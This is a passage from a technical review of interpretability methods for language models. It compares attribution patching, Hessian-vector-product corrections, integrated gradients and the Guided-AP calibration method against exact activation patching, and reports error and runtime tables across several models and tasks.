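| Factual completion, Gemma-2-2B | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
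| Factual completion, Pythia-410M | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |

On IOI, five steps remove more than 80% of the error in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B, but in Pythia-410M the error more than doubles with one step.

A saturating function shows how a correction can overshoot. Suppose a patch raises the log odds of an attention weight from −2 to 4, so that the weight rises by 0.863. Attribution patching estimates a rise of 0.630. The sigmoid curves upwards at −2, and a one-step correction extends that curvature over the whole distance, which gives 2.07. But the sigmoid starts to flatten after 0. Using five steps accounts for the flattening and gives 0.884. Zhang and Wang blame the failure in Pythia-410M on patches like this, which are too large for a single expansion. They found that using at least three steps avoided the problem.

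The small gains on factual completion are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang describe IOI in Pythia-410M as the only case where the patches are too large for the expansion. If so, both five steps and integrated gradients should bring the factual errors close to zero. But both leave errors of 40–64%, and their results agree to within about half a percentage point.

One possible reason is that the metric changes abruptly over a stretch so short that evenly spaced gradients miss it. Corrupting these prompts with a random token in a fixed position might cause such jumps. Another possible reason is that the estimates and the exact patches differ in some detail of the set-up, so the estimates converge to the wrong number. The results for IOI in Pythia-410M support this second explanation, since integrated gradients with 35 points still had an error of 18.47%, no better than with ten. Zhang and Wang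 don't explain the discrepancy, so the factual results show only that the correction didn't work there, not that higher-order curvature is the cause.

#### Where the 72–90% comes from

Zhang and Wang also write that one HVP step reduces the top-five error of attention heads by 72–90%, but the reductions in their table range from 4% for factual completion in Pythia-410M to 92% for the greater-than task in Gemma-2-2B. For IOI in Pythia-410M, the error rises.

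The 72–90% matches a different measurement, the median relative error over all heads and prompts:

| Model | Attribution patching | One-step HVP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% | 72.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | 5.1% | 1.3% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% | 90.4% |

The reductions are medians over prompts, so they differ slightly from what the two error columns imply. The two sets of figures are compatible because they describe different heads. A typical head has a small effect that is already close to linear, and the correction removes most of its small error. The heads that researchers are looking for have much larger errors, and the correction often leaves most of that error in place. On 55 factual prompts in Pythia-410M, one step reduced the median error by 72% but the top-five error only from 68.65% to 65.58%.

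The gains for typical nodes seem robust. When Zhang and Wang replaced one landmark with another, as in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Colosseum is located in", one step of the correction reduced the average error by 54% in GPT-2 Small and 59% in Pythia-410M. For sparse autoencoder features at two layers of GPT-2 Small, it reduced the error on IOI by 81–86%, but there was little error to remove because attribution patching was already very accurate there, with a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects.

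Better estimates can also improve the ranking of heads. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, the estimates found 83% of the top five heads with five steps, up from 70%. With one step, they found only 72.5%.

### The score as a warning

Zhang and Wang tested the reliability score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neuron inputs in Pythia-410M. They counted an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of the bad ones. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

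These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad. The rate was 36% among flagged estimates and about 3% among unflagged ones, so the score is more useful for deciding which estimates to trust than which to reject.

Its accuracy varies with patch size and effect size. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70 overall, but when Zhang and Wang divided components into four equal groups by patch size or effect size, it was above 0.97 in every group except the one with the smallest values. Relative error is a poor measure for tiny effects, where a negligible absolute error can be more than 50% of the effect.

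The share of nodes the score flags also varies. In a separate analysis of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report that the same threshold flagged only 7% of components. Correcting those components reduced the median error by 10%, far less than correcting all components.

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small ranked seventh by exact effect on IOI but 27th by estimate. Its exact effect is 0.765 and its estimate only 0.174. The reliability score of 1.32 is well above the threshold, so the head is correctly flagged, but the actual error is 3.4 times the estimate. The HVP correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th, recovering only 39% of the shortfall. The cubic remainder, 0.361, is larger than the curvature term, 0.230. For this head, the flag is more useful as a reason to run an exact patch than as a reason to apply the correction.

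Calculating a node's score also requires the same HVP as its one-step correction, so using scores to choose which nodes get that correction saves no compute. Flagging nodes can save compute only if the next step requires more of it, as a five-step correction does.

### Local and downstream errors

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's response downstream of the patched node, not from the nonlinearity at the node itself. They think this explains why earlier repairs such as AtP*, which rely on local curvature, are incomplete.

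For attention head outputs, the first claim is true by construction. A head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so any error must arise later, in the following layers, the final normalisation or the metric. Another measurement from GPT-2 Small fits this, as the curvature changes fastest along patches in the first layer and slowest along patches in the last, where almost nothing follows. Gemma-2-2B shows no such steady trend.

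Their measurements on neurons, by contrast, show that most of the error at a neuron's input comes from the neuron's own activation function. Patching a neuron's input has the same true effect as patching its output, so any difference in accuracy between the two estimates must come from that function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neuron inputs and 4.3% for outputs. In Pythia-2.8B, it was 35.4% and 6.2%.

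Results for neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M confirm this. Only the final normalisation and a linear map separate these neurons from the logits, yet the error for their inputs was 33.3% with the raw logit as the metric.

Moving the node to the neuron's output also works better than the HVP correction. In Pythia-410M, the correction reduces the error at the neuron's input to 11.7%, while a plain estimate at the output has an error of 4.3%. Kramár and colleagues use the output as their node.

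The argument against local repairs rests on a comparison made only at neuron inputs. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network with that of the activation function alone. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and had a correlation of 0.04. Using the activation function's curvature as the correction produced errors above 750%.

But these quantities shouldn't match, even when the error is mostly local. Write the neuron's output as $a(z)$ and the metric as $g(a(z))$. By the chain rule,

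$$\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\, g(a(z)) = g'(a)\, a''(z) + g''(a)\, a'(z)^2.$$

In the total, the local curvature $a''$ is multiplied by $g'$, the slope of everything that follows. Because $g'$ varies from neuron to neuron, $a''$ can correlate weakly with the total regardless of where the error arises.

Including the slope doesn't rescue the correction either. In the earlier GELU example (input from −3 to 1, metric slope 2), the exact effect is 1.69 and the estimate at the input is −0.096. The curvature of GELU at −3 is −0.031, so the second-order correction is

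$$\tfrac12 \times 2 \times (-0.031) \times 4^2 \approx -0.50,$$

which moves the estimate to −0.59, further from the truth. Everything after this neuron is linear, so the error is entirely local, and the full HVP gives the same bad answer.

The QK fix avoids this problem because it recomputes the softmax instead of relying on its curvature. GradDrop, the other half of AtP*, changes how gradients flow through later layers, so it isn't a local correction. The fact that local curvature fails as a correction is therefore not evidence against AtP*.

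Zhang and Wang's direct comparisons don't settle the matter either. They left AtP* out of their main table because it works at a different level of detail, and the QK fix doesn't apply to the head outputs and neuron inputs in their smaller test on Pythia-410M. Settling it would require comparing an HVP against the QK fix on queries and keys, using exact patches as the standard.

The experiments show that most of the error for a typical head output comes from second-order curvature in later layers, which the QK fix does not correct.

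### An exact patch takes less compute

A Hessian-vector product measures the curvature along one node's patch, so each node needs a separate one. The nodes can share the base run and the first backward pass, but each needs its own second backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. An exact patch takes one forward pass per node, so it uses less compute than the correction, and it is also more accurate.

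Integrated gradients takes far more computation than exact patching. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so taking ten gradients for each head requires 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that a single task would take about 25 days on one GPU, and they call the method infeasible at this scale. Patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, and they needed those results anyway to measure the errors. The midpoint gradient also takes more computation than exact patching, since it needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass for each node.

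Zhang and colleagues, a team that includes both Zhang and Wang, timed the methods in the same kind of single-layer test on Gemma-2-9B that they used for GradDrop, correcting 256 of a layer's 14,336 neuron outputs. The table gives the layer's total error relative to the true effects on IOI:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches of the top-ranked neurons | 1.292% | 2.61 |
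| One-step HVP | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step HVP | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125.24 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching the entire layer exactly. The same was true for factual completion and subject-verb agreement, where exact patching of the layer took 53 and 69 seconds. More steps hardly help because most of the remaining error comes from the neurons that the method didn't correct.

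In another test, on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took about as long as 15 exact patches. Part of that gap comes from running the patches in batches of 16 and the HVPs one at a time.

To reduce the computation, Zhang and Wang compute a single HVP for all the nodes at once. They differentiate with every node's change included, then read off each node's share of the result. This takes two backward passes per prompt, however many nodes there are. On Pythia-410M, they measured an increase from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds per prompt.

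However, a shared product doesn't isolate the curvature of each node. If $G_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the metric with respect to the changes in nodes $i$ and $j$, the correction for node $i$ becomes

$$\tfrac12 G_{ii} + \tfrac12 \sum_{j \ne i} G_{ij}.$$

Only the first term belongs to the patch of node $i$. The others are interactions with nodes that an exact patch would leave alone.

In the earlier example $m = 2a + ab$, the estimates for patching $a$ and $b$ separately, −1.08 and 0.30, were already exact. A shared HVP makes them wrong by adding half of the −0.18 interaction to each, which gives −1.17 and 0.21. These add up to −0.96, the correct effect of patching both nodes together. Integrated gradients gives the same two numbers when all the nodes move together. Zhang and Wang reject that shared version as an accuracy standard because it mixes in interactions, and the same objection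 applies to a shared HVP.

In real models, interactions can be much larger than a node's own curvature. For IOI in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues took the square root of the sum of each head's squared interactions and divided it by the size of the head's own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152. Interactions of opposite sign may partly cancel in a shared product, but this isn't guaranteed. Randomly flipping the signs of the nodes' changes removes the interactions on average but leaves noise, so estimating one prompt's curvatures well takes many products.

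It is also unclear which version produced which result. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head, which implies a separate product for each head. By that count, a five-step HVP takes as many passes as ten-point integrated gradients, yet they ran the first on Llama-3.1-8B and called the second infeasible. In their circuit benchmark, the accuracy figures come from a separate product for each connection. But they report a time of 5.8 seconds for 32,491 connections on 100 examples in GPT-2 Small. Separate products would have to run at 560,000 per second to match that, so the timing must be for a shared product. The reported speed and accuracy therefore may not come from the same method.

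A researcher who wants to know the effect of a particular node should patch it. A separate HVP is worth computing when the researcher wants to study the curvature itself, for example to learn whether an error comes from second-order curvature or from a sharper nonlinearity. A shared HVP is fast enough to run on every prompt, but a researcher would need to check a sample of its corrections against exact patches before relying on it for individual nodes.

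## Correcting estimates with a few exact patches

We can check the estimates by exactly patching a small sample of nodes. If attribution patching makes similar errors on many nodes, we can also use the errors in the sample to correct the estimates for the other nodes. Zhang and colleagues built a method on this idea, Guided-AP, in October 2026.

### Patterns in the errors

Guided-AP relies on three regularities: a few nodes account for most of the error, errors on the same prompt tend to have the same sign, and a node's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task.

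The evidence that errors are concentrated is clearest for attention heads. On factual completion in Qwen3-8B, correcting 13% of the heads removed 75% of the error in the heads' average effects, so at least that share of the error was in those heads. Errors on neurons seem more spread out. In Gemma-2-9B, exact patches of the roughly 256 top-ranked neurons in a layer removed 12% of the error on IOI, 6% on factual completion and 35% on subject-verb agreement.

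The errors often have the same sign, but not always. For each prompt and layer in Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues checked whether at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign. This was true in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task.

To test whether the errors recur, they split 50 prompts into two halves and compared each head's errors between the halves. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.81 across two models and three tasks. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured connections in GPT-2 Small on individual IOI inputs and found that the exact effects often had a standard deviation close to half their mean. The gradient estimates added substantial noise of their own, and measurements from earlier prompts can't correct an error that changes from one input to the next.

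### A pilot sample and a shift

On a single prompt, Guided-AP corrects the neurons of one layer with a budget of 256 exact patches:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching, sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Pick eight neurons at random from each group and patch these 64 exactly. This is the pilot sample.
3. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
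4. Add the median of the 64 pilot errors to the estimate of every neuron that remains unpatched.

Suppose that a pilot of five neurons has errors of −0.02, −0.03, −0.02, −0.04 and 0.30. The first four estimates are therefore slightly too high and the last is far too low. The median error is −0.02, and adding it lowers the other estimates a little. The mean is 0.038, because the single large error outweighs the other four. Adding the mean would raise estimates that are mostly too high already. If the unpatched neurons have errors like these five, the choice matters a good deal:

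| Shift | Errors that remain | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.02, −0.03, −0.02, −0.04, 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Median, −0.02 | 0, −0.01, 0, −0.02, 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Mean, 0.038 | −0.058, −0.068, −0.058, −0.078, 0.262 | 0.524 |

Shifting all the estimates by the median error minimizes the total absolute error. This shift doesn't correct the estimate for the neuron with the large error, which needs an exact patch.

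The median also did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, the median reduced the error by 17.3% relative to verification alone, and the mean by 5.0%. On factual completion the two were almost equal, at 26.2% and 25.6%.

Patching a random sample is useful even though the verified neurons also have known errors, because neurons with large estimates aren't typical of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues verified the top 256 neurons and shifted the others by their median error, the total error rose by 93% on IOI and 80% on subject-verb agreement, and fell by 3% on factual completion.

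A small pilot is enough because the precision of a sample median depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the layer. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound that gives the median of 64 pilot errors at least a 98.8% chance of lying between the 30th and 70th percentiles of all the errors in the layer. In their tests, pilots of 32 and 64 neurons worked about equally well, and pilots of 128 were not consistently better.

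### What the shift has to gain

Each patch used in the pilot leaves one fewer for verifying large estimates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the reduction in total error equals the gain from the best possible shift, minus what is lost by using the pilot's median instead, minus the extra error that the displaced verification would have removed. If a layer's errors balance around zero, no shift reduces the error and the pilot is wasted.

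On factual completion in Gemma-2-9B, the best shift would have removed 27.4% of the error left after verification alone. Using the pilot's median instead reduced this by 0.8 percentage points, and verifying fewer neurons reduced it by another 0.4, leaving the measured gain of 26.2%. The second loss is small because the neurons no longer verified mostly ranked between about 193rd and 256th, and their errors are a tiny part of the layer's total. On subject-verb agreement, where verification is more effective, verifying fewer neurons reduced the gain by 1.4 points.

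### Results for the same runtime

The main test covers three MLP layers in each of three models. Zhang and colleagues gave Guided-AP and verification alone the same runtime and compared their average absolute errors:

| Model | Task | Prompts | Error reduction | Reduction with double-precision scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | IOI | 100 | 17.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Factual completion | 100 | 26.2% | 23.4% |
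| Gemma-2-9B | Subject-verb agreement | 100 | 19.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | IOI | 52 | 24.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Factual completion | 56 | 12.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Subject-verb agreement | 53 | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | IOI | 10 | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Factual completion | 31 | 17.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Subject-verb agreement | 40 | 13.7% | 8.0% |

In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had the lower error on at least 96 of the 100 prompts for every task. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Gemma-2 models cap their logits, which adds a nonlinear step after the last layer. The gains also appear in Qwen3, which has no such cap, so they don't seem to depend on capping.

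However, both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma-2-9B. Guided-AP therefore helps researchers who want accurate effect sizes for a whole layer, but it offers little if they only want to find the most important neurons.

It is also unclear why thousands of neurons should share an offset. Curvature could give their errors the same sign, but those errors should be close to zero for neurons that the patch barely changes. For a neuron with the same activation in both runs, the original estimate of zero is correct, so shifting it introduces an error.

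Rounding may be part of the explanation. Every exact effect on a prompt is computed by subtracting the same base metric, so a rounding error in that metric shifts all the measured effects equally. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the exact effects with the final step, from the last hidden state to the logits, in double precision. The same estimates showed smaller gains when measured against these values (last column of the table). Most of the gain came back when the pilot also used the more precise values (16.3% for IOI in Gemma-2-9B), so rounding in the final step can't be the whole cause. The rest of the model still ran in single precision, so finding out how much of the offset is real would require running the whole model in double precision.

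### Reaching a fixed accuracy

A researcher may care less about the error after a given time than about the time it takes to reach a given error. Zhang and colleagues measured how many exact patches verification alone needed to bring a layer's total error down to 1% of its total effects in Gemma-2-9B:

| Task | Guided-AP, 256 patches | Verification alone, to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.94% in 2.08 seconds | 2,416 patches, 16.37 seconds |
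| Factual completion | 1.20% in 1.30 seconds | 5,664 patches, 21.84 seconds |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.71% in 1.25 seconds | 32 patches, 0.43 seconds |

Guided-AP was 7.9 times as fast on IOI but missed the target on factual completion. On subject-verb agreement, 32 exact patches were enough and took about a third of the time.

The IOI result is the exception. Zhang and colleagues set targets of 2%, 1% and 0.5% for each of the nine combinations of model and task, and Guided-AP reached the target faster in only one of the 27 cases. Attribution patching needed at most 16 exact patches to reach the 2% target. Guided-AP never reached 0.5%, though it might have with more than 256 patches.

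Guided-AP looks much better in a later comparison in Qwen3-32B, where verification alone took 5.9 to 14.7 times as long to reach the same error. However, the target was the error Guided-AP had achieved, which favours it. Verification slows down sharply once it has checked the largest estimates, so a small difference in the target can mean thousands of extra patches.

### Comparison with other corrections

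Zhang and colleagues also included Guided-AP in their single-layer test in Gemma-2-9B, alongside AtP*'s GradDrop ranking, HVP corrections and integrated gradients. They used 30 prompts per task and counted Guided-AP's 64 pilot patches towards the same limit of 256 neurons per layer.

| Method | IOI | Factual completion | Subject-verb agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 1.230% | 0.723% | 1.3–2.7 |
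| Verification alone | 1.292% | 1.725% | 0.909% | 1.3–2.6 |
| AtP* with verification | 1.286% | 1.721% | 0.898% | 2.6–3.5 |
| HVP, one step | 1.321% | 1.758% | 1.029% | 18.7–18.8 |
| HVP, five steps | 1.313% | 1.757% | 0.928% | 169–170 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.313% | 1.757% | 0.924% | 73–74 |

Using eight points for integrated gradients doubled the time and left the errors unchanged.

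Guided-AP has the lowest error on every task because it is the only method in the table that changes the estimates of all the other neurons, about 14,000 per layer. The comparison therefore shows the value of the shift but gives little evidence of how accurate the derivative methods are on the neurons they correct. The shift doesn't depend on a particular ranking, so a researcher could combine it with the GradDrop ranking, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report that combination.

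### Learning from earlier prompts

When a study covers many prompts of one task, Guided-AP can measure errors on some prompts and apply the results to the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 exact patches across 50 calibration prompts, starting with the largest estimates for each prompt, and evaluated the results on 100 new prompts.

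The measured errors have two uses. They can guide the choice of heads to verify on each new prompt, or they can correct a head's average effect over the whole dataset without any further patches. Take two heads with these errors on four prompts:

| Head | Errors | Mean error | Mean size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding 0.2 to every estimate for head A removes its error. No constant improves the estimates for head B, which are right on average but all individually inaccurate. A researcher who can run only one exact patch per prompt should therefore run it on head B. Choosing which estimates to verify depends on the size of the errors, while correcting an average also depends on their sign.

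To choose which heads to patch, Guided-AP predicts the size of each head's error from the head's estimate on the new prompt and its record in calibration. A record with few measurements is unreliable, so the prediction also uses the pattern across all heads. After $n$ measurements, the head's own record has a weight of $n/(n+5)$, which is one half when $n = 5$.

The correction for a head's average is the mean of its measured errors. It helps only if it has the same sign as the true mean error and is less than twice as large. If the true mean error is 0.1, a correction of 0.15 halves the error, but 0.25 increases it.

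Compared with uncorrected estimates, the error in the average effects changed as follows:

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | 75% lower | 79% lower |
| Subject-verb agreement | 19% lower | 25% lower |
| IOI | 5% higher | 52% higher |

The reductions on factual completion are large, but uncorrected estimates are easier to beat than verification. The gains on subject-verb agreement aren't statistically established.

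The failure on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B probably comes from how calibration selects its measurements. It patches a head mainly on prompts where the head's estimate is large, which may be where the estimate overshoots. Suppose a head has an error of −0.4 on two prompts out of ten and 0.1 on the other eight. Its mean error is 0, but if calibration measures only the first two prompts, Guided-AP will subtract 0.4 from an average that was already correct. Zhang and colleagues say the result is consistent with this kind of bias. Measuring some heads at random, as the single-prompt version does, would be an obvious way to avoid this bias.

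Even estimates that need correcting help reduce error. When Zhang and colleagues ignored the estimates and averaged the exact effects from the same 1,600 patches, the error was 5.8 to 14.9 times as high as when they used those patches to correct the estimates.

### When calibration pays for itself

Calibration took between 384 and 1,050 seconds for each model and task, including the time to load the model. Verification alone can spend that time on more exact patches. Zhang and colleagues projected the costs for a study of 10,000 prompts and compared the errors at equal total cost. They also tested ProbeCal, a variant that replaces the exact patches in calibration with randomised HVPs, eight per prompt. The table shows the change in error relative to verification alone, with 16 or 128 exact patches on each new prompt:

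| Task and model | Guided-AP, 16 | Guided-AP, 128 | ProbeCal, 16 | ProbeCal, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Qwen3-8B | −12% | −7% | −17% | −19% |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-7B | +29% | −12% | +39% | −15% |
| Factual completion, Qwen3-8B | +20% | −2% | +17% | −31% |
| Factual completion, Qwen2.5-7B | +18% | +2% | +5% | −35% |
| Subject-verb agreement, Qwen3-8B | −3% | −4% | −2% | −12% |
| Subject-verb agreement, Qwen2.5-7B | −2% | −3% | −1% | −19% |

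With 16 patches per prompt, both methods did worse than verification alone in three of the six settings. On factual completion, the heads with the largest estimates also have the largest errors, so a learned ranking helps little when there are few patches. ProbeCal did better with 128 patches, and it reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 46%, less than Guided-AP did.

Lower error didn't always mean a better list of important heads. In one IOI setting, ProbeCal reduced the error by 11% but also lowered the share of the top ten heads found from 99.2% to 97.0%.

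Calibration is rarely worthwhile in shorter studies. With 100 prompts, the computation it required made verification alone the better choice in every setting. With 1,000 prompts, verification was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons, and the learned rankings were significantly better in none. Where a learned ranking did become worthwhile with 16 patches per prompt, it took between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts. Correcting average effects became worthwhile sooner, after about 500 to 2,700 prompts in the settings where it helped at all. These thresholds are projected from measured computation and from errors on 100 prompts, since Zhang and colleagues didn't run a study of that length.
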